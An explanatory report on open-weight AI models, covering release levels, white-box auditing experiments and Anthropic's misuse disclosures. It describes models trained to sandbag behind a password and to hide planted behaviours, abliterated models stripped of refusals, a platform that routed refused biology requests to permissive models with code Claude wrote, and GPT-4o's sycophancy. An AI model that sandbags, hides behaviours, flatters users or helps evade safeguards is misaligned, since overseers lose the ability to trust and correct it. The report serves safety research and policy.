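# Safety and security standards for open-weight AI models, and whether openness helps or hinders monitoring

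## What are open-weight models, and what does monitoring them mean?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on suitable hardware and change it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model by sending requests to a service. Anthropic's Claude and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT are closed. The recent Kimi models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI are open-weight, as are Nvidia's Nemotron and many of Alibaba's Qwen models.

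Defenders of open weights argue that openness lets many outsiders examine a model and build safeguards for it. Critics answer that once the weights are public, nobody can take them back or monitor how people use them. Testing either claim requires specifying what a developer publishes, how the model reaches its users, and what can be observed at each step.

### Weights, code and data

A language model consists of a program and a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. The program turns a text into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each word or word fragment that could come next. Training adjusts the weights until those predictions are good. The program is fairly short, while the weights hold what the model has learned, and most of the money spent on a model goes into producing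 them. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a 1.56-terabyte download, according to Willison (2026).

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat the weights as the most important component for governance because access to them lets someone repurpose a model. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a small dataset, to change its behaviour. This costs very little compared with the original training. They can also copy the file and share it. A developer can delete its own upload, but it cannot delete the copies other people have saved.

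Open source is a stricter standard than open weights. In software, it means that the source code is public and its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. A fully open-source AI model comes with its training data and training code as well as its weights, so outsiders could in principle rebuild it and check what went into it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives GPT-J, GPT-Neo and BLOOM as examples. The first two came from the collective EleutherAI, which also published a training dataset. More than 1,000 researchers developed BLOOM in the open.

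Open-weight models are often called "open source". Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, considers the term an imprecise shorthand because the developers of these models usually keep back the data and the code. Moonshot, for example, describes Kimi K3 as open-source. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, lists what the company published: the weights, a technical report and three pieces of training infrastructure. The list does not include the training data, so K3 is an open-weight model. Its licence also restricts commercial use by requiring any company with revenue above $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling K3 as a cloud service, as Graham and Xu explain in *Kimi’s Tightrope*.

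Licence terms of this kind may deter a large cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but they do much less to stop someone who intends to ignore them. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta's open models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence forbade it. For safety, what people can do with the file matters more than what the licence permits.

### Release as a spectrum

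Access to a model can range from secret to a public file, with several arrangements in between. Solaiman set out six levels of access, based on systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. The scheme remains a common reference; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, starts from it. Five steps in this range matter for monitoring.

| Step | What people outside the developer can do | What the developer can still see and do |
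|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | See all use and switch the model off |
| Hosted access | Send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) | Track accounts and requests, limit their rate, revoke access |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Supply data and get a customised version, which stays on the developer's servers | The same, and inspect the data |
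| Gated download | Download the weights after approval | Know the approved recipients, but not what they do with the file |
| Public weights | Download, run, change and redistribute the model without asking | Observe only what users do on its own service or choose to make public |

Solaiman counts fine-tuning through an API as one form of API access. This report treats it as a separate step because a user can change the model's behaviour substantially while the changed weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can therefore still withdraw a customised version that turns out to be dangerous.

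The main divide is between hosted fine-tuning, where the developer runs the model, and gated download, where approved users receive the weights. Developers who host a model can offer its capabilities through a controlled interface, which lets them enforce rules, monitor use and revoke access. Researchers call this structured access. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the developer can do none of this without that person's cooperation. Gating slows the spread of the weights, but Solaiman considers it an unreliable technical mechanism because an approved recipient can send them to somebody else. Weights can also leak before a developer plans to release them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

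A developer can also move along the spectrum through staged release, widening access as evidence allows. In 2019, OpenAI published four increasingly large versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Once someone has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer withdraw that access.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) points out that people use "open-source" both for models with every component public and for models with only some components available to download, and that the benefits and risks depend on which components are released.

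### How an open model reaches its users

People can use an open model without handling its weights, either through the developer's own service or through an inference host (a company that runs open models on its servers and sells access). They can also self-host it, which means running it on hardware they own or rent, with no outside party handling the requests. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on its own platform on July 16, 2026, and put the weights on Hugging Face, the best-known site for downloading open models, on July 27. From then on, other companies could host it under the licence, and anyone with enough hardware could run it privately.

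Moonshot can monitor use of its own platform much as OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor theirs. Requests arrive at its servers, so it can record them, filter them and close accounts.

When an inference host runs the model, the host takes over that position. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent, and told Reuters that the Chinese models it uses run only through approved service providers based in the United States, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This protects Airbnb's data, as the company says, but it also means that Alibaba, the company best placed to study how Qwen behaves, does not handle those conversations. Whether anyone looks for misuse in them depends on Airbnb and its providers.

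Self-hosting removes the intermediary. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "local hosting" only for a user's own machines, while "self-hosting" can include rented cloud servers. It describes models on local hardware as harder or impossible to monitor, and notes that a malicious user can adapt one and produce harmful content unobserved. The same privacy attracts hospitals and banks with sensitive records.

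Cost limits who can take this route with the largest models. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors even in a compressed format, costing about $200,000 before servers. They also estimate that running a model takes around 20 per cent more memory than the model itself occupies. By that rule, Kimi K3 at its published size would need about 14 of Nvidia's larger H200 processors, or roughly $450,000 at early-2025 prices. Renting processors lowers the initial cost considerably, and small models need little or no special hardware. A version of DeepSeek's R1 with 8 billion parameters, for example, runs on a personal computer. The models that are easiest to run unobserved therefore tend to be the weaker ones, though a well-funded group could run the strong ones without great difficulty.

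The three routes also leave very uneven records. OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many different models, publishes usage data that journalists and officials often cite. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of its American traffic, measured in tokens (the units of text that models process). *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes this figure from a congressional report, which cautions that such data could "drastically understate" real use because requests to models on private infrastructure don't pass through OpenRouter.

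Users of a closed product may also never learn that it is built on an open-weight model. Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, built a proprietary model on Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. Anysphere's model is a derivative, which is a model made by changing another model's weights.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Open models had been closing in on closed ones, and by mid-2025 Özcan and colleagues described them as catching up within a few months. Kimi K3 made this a political issue. Moonshot said the model still trailed the best from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it came close enough, at a fraction of the cost, to alarm people in Silicon Valley and Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Thorbecke's *Kimi panic is a Sputnik moment for 'Open' AI*. The White House was reportedly considering whether to put Chinese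 laboratories on the Entity List, which would in effect cut off American access without a licence, according to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026). The administration also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot denied it. On July 24 a group of technology companies published an open letter against restrictions. On July 27, the day the K3 weights became public, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei replied that he had never sought a ban but wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

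In August the White House drew up a voluntary plan to review advanced models but exempt open ones, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. By November officials were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Hindustan Times, but they had not restricted that use.

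### Three things that visibility can mean

Much of this argument is about whether anyone can see what is going on, and the word "see" covers at least three different things.

Seeing into a model means examining its weights and its internal states as it processes a request. Only the developer and the people it admits can do this with a closed model, while anyone with the hardware and skill can do it with an open-weight model. Unlike open-source models, open-weight models do not come with their training data, so outsiders can study the model but cannot check what data it was trained on.

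Monitoring a model's use means knowing who asks it for what. This depends on how users get access to the model, and only indirectly on whether the weights are public. Anthropic found that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported accounts. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, attributes this partly to the company's oversight of the system on which Claude runs. The developer of a self-hosted model has no comparable view of how it is used. When a model is closed, the public learns only what the developer decides to disclose about its use.

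Monitoring a model's spread means knowing which copies and derivatives exist, who holds them and what has changed in them. The question hardly arises for a closed model unless someone steals the weights, but for an open model the answer is always incomplete. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for versions modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. That number covers only what people chose to upload and label, and versions kept private appear in no catalogue. Commercial adoption is not much easier to track. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the congressional investigation into Chinese models found them widespread in the American economy but could not establish how widespread.

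In their July 2026 exchange, the two sides talked past each other because they were concerned with different kinds of monitoring. Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), objects that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", which is a concern about inspecting the model itself. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, objects that it is very difficult to monitor how people use open models. Both points can apply to the same model. A university laboratory can download Kimi K3 and study its internals for months, but neither the laboratory nor Moonshot will learn what a stranger is doing with another copy.

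The two sides agree about spread, since the signatories concede that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They disagree about whether wider examination of a model will lead to better safeguards. The signatories expect that it will, while Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

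## Do open weights let safety researchers see more?

Open weights let outside researchers run tests that hosted services do not allow, and a large share of published research on language models now relies on open-weight models. It is less clear how many extra flaws those tests uncover. In recent experiments, tools that read a model's internal states helped auditors with some models and misled them with others.

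### The argument of the July 2026 letter

"Open Weights and American AI Leadership", the letter that Microsoft and other companies published on July 24, 2026, is mostly about competition, cost and control over data. Its safety argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Closed models are not safe simply because they are closed. Attackers can breach them, users can misuse them, and they can fail without outsiders noticing.
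2. Anyone can examine an open model, test it and change it.
3. Many teams working on the same model will find and repair flaws that its developer would miss, as happened with open-source software.
4. Openness may therefore be one of the most important ways to make AI safe, and policymakers should avoid premature restrictions on it.

The signatories word this conclusion cautiously, but it depends on assumptions they do not defend. Researchers with the weights must be able to find flaws they would miss through a hosted service, and their fixes must reach the copies people use. For openness to make AI safer in general, what researchers learn from open models must also apply to closed ones.

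Twenty-five organisations signed the open letter at launch, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and Mozilla. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing. OpenAI joined within a day, and Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) lists it among 32 signatories. By August 2 the letter had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. A later version of the list has about 270 names, including Google and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

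Many of these companies sell chips, cloud services or products built on open models, so the number of signatures is weak evidence about safety. There is also some double counting. Huxiu's *微软等25家机构联名公开信支持开放权重AI模型* (2026) points out that the American Innovators Network, a lobby group, signed alongside Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, the two investors that founded it. The longer list does include organisations whose research depends on access to model weights, such as EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire.

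In October 2023, Mozilla and Columbia University coordinated a statement, signed by more than 1,800 people, that called openness "an antidote not a poison" for AI safety. On November 19, 2024, they brought over 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to San Francisco for the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports the participants' conclusion that openness can improve safety because it allows independent scrutiny, lets many groups build their own safeguards, and brings more cultures into decisions about what counts as harm.

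The convening's participants used "openness" to mean public weights, safety tools that work together, and public governance. They treated safety as a property of the whole system around a model as much as of the model itself. They also acknowledged large gaps, such as too few tests for languages other than English and for models that handle images or sound. The proceedings record the judgement of people who mostly favoured openness already, and the convening ran no experiments to test that judgement.

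### What access to the weights allows

Security specialists distinguish black-box tests, which use only a system's inputs and outputs, from white-box tests, which also use its inner workings. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) applies this distinction to AI and adds intermediate and supplementary kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What a tester can do | Who usually has it |
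|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and study the answers | Any user of a hosted service |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Users of some programming interfaces |
| De facto white-box | Run any test on the internals and fine-tune the model, but not copy the weights | People the developer admits |
| White-box | All of this, and copy the weights | The developer, and anyone who downloads an open model |
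| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, code, documentation and internal test results | The developer and people it admits; the public, in part, for fully open models |

White-box access lets researchers read a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a text. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise activations that tend to accompany deceptive answers. They can use an additional network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break activations down into features that people can interpret, such as a feature for government regulation. They can also add a pattern to the activations and observe how the answers change, which is called steering. Finally, they can compute gradients, which show how small changes inside the model would alter its output. Gradients make the search for prompts that break a safeguard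 much more efficient.

*Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (September 2026) examines internal representations in 23 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama and gpt-oss families, ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. It compares models before and after safety training, as well as versions specialised in detecting harmful content. Outsiders can only do this when the developer has published weights from several stages. Open models also let researchers share their tools. François and colleagues cite Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's open Gemma 2 models, which saves other laboratories from training their own.

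Fine-tuning can show whether a model still has a capability that it no longer displays. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B that they had trained to lose hazardous biological knowledge. One version scored 26 per cent on a biology test, about what guessing would produce. The best of five prompt-based attacks raised this only to 28 per cent, so a tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Altering the model itself raised the score to 66 per cent, close to the original model's 70. Some hosted services also offer fine-tuning, but the developer decides what training to permit.

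A downloaded model also stays the same, which makes it easier to check other researchers' results. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how closed services change while researchers are using them. On a test of recognising prime numbers, scores differed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI has since withdrawn both of those GPT-3.5 versions, so nobody can repeat the experiment on them. A closed product may also combine the model with hidden instructions, filters and web search, and an outsider cannot tell which component produced an answer.

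Researchers avoid these problems if they run an open model themselves, keep a copy and record their software and hardware settings. They may still face them if they use the same model through an inference host, which chooses its own settings and filters.

Researchers can answer some questions without a model's weights. Michaelov and colleagues consider a closed model sufficient to show that a behaviour is possible, since one example proves it. Outsiders also test closed products regularly. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a team at Huawei compared 32 open models with eight commercial ones and found weaknesses in the commercial services. The signatories' claim that closed models can fail without outsiders noticing is true of some failures, but the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) is more accurate in general when it states that flaws in closed models are harder for outsiders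 to discover.

### Do auditors with white-box access find more?

Auditing experiments come closest to showing whether open weights let safety researchers see more. Researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and auditors who do not know what it is try to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in its training rewards. In later experiments, researchers varied the tools that auditors could use.

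The UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic ran an auditing game on sandbagging, which means performing below one's ability in a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

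The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and read activations with probes. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly labelling all three normal ones as sandbagging. They were then allowed to fine-tune the models for another 80 person-hours and got two of the five right, one fewer than if they had called every model normal.

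The individual methods did better than the overall score suggests. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many different tests, which black-box methods failed to do, but the planted habits also caused false positives on normal models. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes raised the scores of normal models too, so it is a poor way to identify which models are sandbagging. It is still a good precaution before a dangerous-capability test, and Taylor and colleagues recommend it to developers. Their evidence comes from ten models, including a practice round, and one team of auditors. The researchers also trained the sandbagging models specifically to fool an evaluator, so models that learn to sandbag by accident may be easier to catch.

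Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They produced 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could guess up to ten times per investigation, and succeeded if one guess was right.

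With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of investigations. It did best with black-box tools in which a second AI model wrote many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0 per cent with a tool that had the target continue raw text instead of answering a question, and to 53.2 per cent with one that had the target write the user's side of a conversation.

White-box tools had mixed results. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models with the more effective training against disclosure, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Steering the models towards honesty cut the rate to 22.3 per cent overall, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent pursued these false leads.

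Reading a model's internals helped in some cases. Among the easier models, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 investigations by chat. It found the bias in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed it towards features connected with regulation. But it found the bias in 15 with the text-continuation tool, which doesn't use the model's internals.

These results support a weaker claim than the one in the letter, although they do not show that weights are useless to auditors. The agent used a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had the right evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion. A more capable auditor may make better use of the same tools. Black-box methods also worked best on models that revealed their faults in conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026), another auditing experiment with planted biases,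 found a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model stated its bias and how often a black-box auditor detected it. Safety researchers worry most about models that do not reveal their faults this way.

Some methods labeled "black-box" are not available through a chat window. An auditor needs control over the exact input to make a model continue raw text or write the user's part. Anyone with the weights has that control, but on a hosted service the developer decides whether to allow it. Developers have a good reason to refuse, since the Huawei team found that such features also make commercial models easier to attack.

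*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes the opposing case that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit because it tests the system as it will behave in practice, and that it carries fewer risks than stronger access. The AuditBench results fit this view when the task is to find a hidden behaviour. They do not address hidden capabilities, where fine-tuning had a clear advantage in both the biology and sandbagging experiments.

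### How much research uses open models

The letter's argument requires many teams to actually examine open models, not just to be able to. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and identified about 157,000 published between January 2023 and June 2026 whose authors had used a language model in their research. In the first half of 2026, open-weight models appeared in 44.0 per cent of the papers that used a single family of models and 87.2 per cent of those that used several. Papers that used several families are more likely to be studies of the models themselves.

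These figures cover all research that uses language models, not just safety research. They also count any use of a model, so a paper that sends a few questions to Qwen through a hosted service counts as much as one that analyses the model's activations.

Researchers study some open models much more than others. Qwen appeared in 62.1 per cent of the papers that compared several families, almost as many as OpenAI's GPT models. Moonshot's Kimi models appeared in 4.8 per cent of them, and in only 19 of the 16,125 papers that relied on one family. The cost of running such large models is a likely reason, although their age and popularity will also have played a part. A powerful open model can therefore receive little scrutiny. The open-source community has long had the same problem with important programs that few people review.

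Much of this research now depends on Chinese developers. Their models made up 60.5 per cent of open-weight use in the single-family papers, while use of Meta's Llama was falling. American restrictions that covered research use would take away models that many scientists, including some safety researchers, now use. Dunivin also cautions against reading the growth as a commitment to open science, since researchers also choose models for price, performance and availability.

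### Where the comparison with open-source software fails

The letter's signatories cite open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. A programmer who reads source code can find the line that causes a fault, explain why, and check that a fix works. Huxiu points out that nobody can read billions of weights this way, and argues that the letter in effect replaces "people can read it, so it is safe" with "people can test it, so it is safe".

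Testing is valuable, but it leaves uncertainty. Che and colleagues point out that there are more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The model may be capable of worse behaviour than they find. Testing can easily miss a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger.

Interpretability tools are meant to let researchers read a model's internals as well as test its behaviour, but they are still some way from doing so. One AuditBench model wrote programs that passed only the specific tests it had been shown. A sparse autoencoder, one such tool, picked out a relevant feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditing agent responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour.

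The lack of training data also weakens the comparison with open-source software. Casper and colleagues explain that auditors need this information to trace a problem to its source in the data or the training method. Without it, they may find that a model gives biased answers but not know whether the cause was the original text collection, the safety training or a deliberate choice. Michaelov and colleagues likewise conclude that weights are only sometimes enough to explain how a model works. Fully open models are much closer to open-source software.

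Faults are also harder to repair in open models. A closed model's developer can fix a fault for every user at once by changing the service, but when an open model's developer publishes a corrected version, earlier copies and derivatives keep the fault until their holders replace them. Other software has this problem too, since many people neglect to install updates. But most users of a program benefit from a security update, while someone who wants a model to produce harmful content has good reason to keep the faulty version. Downloaded files don't change, which lets such users avoid the repair but also lets researchers repeat experiments.

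François and colleagues make a somewhat different comparison, to security tools that both attackers and defenders use. They quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which describes a general consensus among specialists that publishing such tools does more good than harm, partly because many attackers will get them anyway. This argument is about who benefits from a capability, and it doesn't show that researchers can understand the weights any better.

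### Do findings carry over to closed models?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), using data from 2025, put the best open models about a year behind the best closed ones. Kimi K3 has since narrowed that gap. Even a short delay matters if a dangerous behaviour first appears in the strongest systems, because outsiders will have no open model in which to study it during that delay.

An open model that performs similarly to a closed one may still behave differently. Michaelov and colleagues warn that even a new version of the same model can differ considerably from the previous one, so researchers have even less reason to assume that a result for Qwen holds for Claude. Closed products also add filters and hidden instructions to their models, which a study of an open model on its own leaves out. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own work. They planted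 behaviours in one base model through narrow fine-tuning, and behaviours that arise during normal training may leave less obvious traces.

Some knowledge from open models carries over to closed ones. Testers can develop an attack on an open model and then try it on a closed one, and Casper and colleagues list these transfer attacks among the methods that need only black-box access to the target. Methods carry over more easily than results. A developer can apply a probe design or an auditing tool from open-model research to its own closed model, where it has all the access it needs. The benefit then depends on whether the developer uses the tool and discloses what it finds.

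### Giving vetted researchers access to closed models

Researchers can run white-box tests without public weights if a developer gives them access. Casper and colleagues describe several ways to provide this access without leaking the weights. A developer can build an interface that runs the researchers' tests on its own servers and returns only the results. It can also invite them into a secure facility and bind them by contract, as companies in other audited industries do.

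Such an arrangement could reveal more than downloading a model's weights does. Vetted auditors could receive the training data, internal test results and details of how people use the product, which the developers of open-weight models seldom publish. They could also study the strongest models directly, so they would not need to establish whether findings from other models apply.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses who examines the model, which version they see, and for how long. It may also control what the auditors publish. Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024 that, as far as the public knew, companies had given outside auditors of their most advanced systems only black-box access and limited documentation. Google claimed in 2021, while lobbying over the European Union's AI Act, that auditing inputs and outputs would always be better than direct access to source code.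 Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. At a minimum, they want auditors to state what access they had, so that readers can judge how far to trust an audit that finds no problems.

Vetting also limits the number of teams and makes their work harder to check. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have better access to closed models than most outsiders, but they used Meta's open Llama for the sandbagging and AuditBench experiments and published the altered models. Any laboratory with the hardware can repeat those audits or try a new method on the same models. With a closed model, each new team would need the developer's permission.

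## What monitoring does a developer lose when it releases the weights?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can still monitor its own service, but it cannot see what people do with copies they run themselves, and it cannot correct or withdraw those copies. How much it loses depends on how well monitoring works on closed services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is useful evidence because it covers the company's failures as well as its successes.

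### The steps of monitoring on a closed service

Monitoring begins with a record of requests. When someone uses a closed model, the request goes to the developer's servers or to a cloud company that sells access to it. The provider can store the request, the answer and the sender's account. Some business customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep the content. Someone who self-hosts a model may keep a log, but nobody else receives it.

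The provider then looks for suspicious requests. Classifiers, programs trained to recognise content such as instructions for enhancing a virus, can check requests as they arrive and either block an answer at once or send the conversation to a human reviewer. An open model's developer can publish a classifier with the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can easily switch the classifier off.

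A single request rarely reveals what someone is doing, so investigators examine the other activity on the account that sent it. Email addresses, payments and network connections can lead them to further accounts. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Each conversation looked like ordinary role play, and only the wider operation revealed the deception. If the studio had run an open model on its own servers, the model's developer would have had no accounts to connect.

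Once investigators identify an operation, the provider can close its accounts, warn other companies and inform the authorities. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months. These totals are a poor measure of harm, since they include accounts banned for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from a country where Anthropic does not offer it, and a single operation can open thousands of accounts. If a model is self-hosted, the developer cannot revoke access and has no evidence to pass on.

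The developer of a closed model can use what it has learned from misuse to retrain the model or add a filter, and the change reaches every user. It can also withdraw the model completely. With an open model, none of these changes affects copies that people have already saved.

### The biological cases that Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's report of September 10, 2026, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Five cases involve biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic knows of no other company that has published such evidence about its own platform.

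The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they were building a weapon or intended harm. Their research was dual-use, meaning that the same results could help someone develop a vaccine or make a pathogen more dangerous.

| Research | How users reached Claude | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to how chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity, planned for a military research institute | A platform that hid its users' location and used a zero-data-retention service | Blocked a grant application, but did not stop later editing of research papers |
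| Adaptation of highly lethal bird flu to mammals | Rented American servers and an anonymous email account | Kept the work off stronger models, so the researcher used two weaker ones |
| Genes that help orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not block it; Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application in about an hour |
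| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for optimising them | An account that evaded regional restrictions | Largely did not intervene |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Accounts that evaded regional restrictions | Largely did not intervene |

In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for chikungunya research. The applicants proposed to identify mutations that enhance the virus, build them into infectious copies, and select the most harmful versions in live animals. Anthropic's investigators looked further after the block because of the content and a link to a military institute.

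They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The zero-data-retention service hid the content of the scientists' requests. But the platform's developers also used Claude to write their software, through separate accounts that Anthropic could examine. In those sessions, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals, and they built a system to send refused requests to a competitor's model.

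Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the network that disguised the traffic, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days, and within weeks it was using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the platform. Its customers continued to reach Claude through zero-data-retention services. The operator also began sending biology requests directly to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this routing because the developers presented it as a way to avoid unnecessary refusals.

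### What self-hosting would have hidden

If the same scientists had run an open model on their own servers, its developer would have had no requests to block and no accounts to investigate. The scientists would not have needed to disguise their traffic either, since a downloaded model has no regional restrictions to evade. A funder would still have seen the grant application, and other scientists might eventually have read the results, but neither would necessarily have learned that the researchers had used AI, or for what.

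The bird flu case suggests that a developer also loses the ability to limit risky work to weaker models. The classifiers did not stop the researcher, who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but they confined the work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help with study design and data analysis, though the company has an interest in concluding that its safeguards worked. A researcher with downloaded weights could have used the strongest open model that the available hardware could run, without any classifier.

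Another case in the report comes close to a real example of self-hosting. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks and can produce an intelligence dossier on any phone number without a warrant. It runs entirely on local computers with local AI models. Anthropic discovered it only because the consultant had used Claude for the engineering. Banning the account ended that help but did not affect the finished platform. Anthropic does not name the local models, but whoever developed them has no equivalent way to see the dossiers they produce or cut off access.

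The scientists went to this trouble to use Claude even though they could have downloaded open models. They may have wanted a more capable model, or one they did not have to host. Either way, Anthropic could observe them only because they found Claude worth the inconvenience. As open models become stronger and easier to run, more people with something to hide can avoid monitored services. The average user may not care about monitoring, so the share of all use that moves to private hardware could understate how much investigators lose.

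### A model that OpenAI could roll back and one it could not

OpenAI has released both open-weight and closed models, which allows a fairly direct comparison. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring an earlier version on April 28.

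The rollback limited the damage without requiring users to do anything, though it did not undo any harm from those three days. OpenAI could also use the episode to change its training. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI announced that it was revising how it collects user feedback, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

OpenAI had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model. If someone had found a similar fault in it, OpenAI could only have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Casper and colleagues put the model's downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. That figure is only a rough guide to how widely copies had spread, because one person or automated system can download a file many times.

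Withdrawing a model also has drawbacks for users. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it after some subscribers asked for more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI (2026) later announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, but keep it available to software developers through the API for the time being. People who relied on the model in ChatGPT could have kept it if its weights had been open, because a developer cannot recall released weights, even when the model is dangerous.

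### Amodei's position

In a post on Anthropic's website on July 27, 2026, Dario Amodei responded to reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban on open weights and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He mainly worries that authoritarian governments could build more powerful AI than the United States does and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers open weights irrelevant to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and never publishes.

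His secondary concern is that people could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves could have serious alignment problems (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). He writes that open models potentially present a higher risk here than closed ones because safeguards are very difficult to apply to them, their use is very difficult to monitor, and nobody can withdraw them after release. He does not think banning American businesses from using them would help, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

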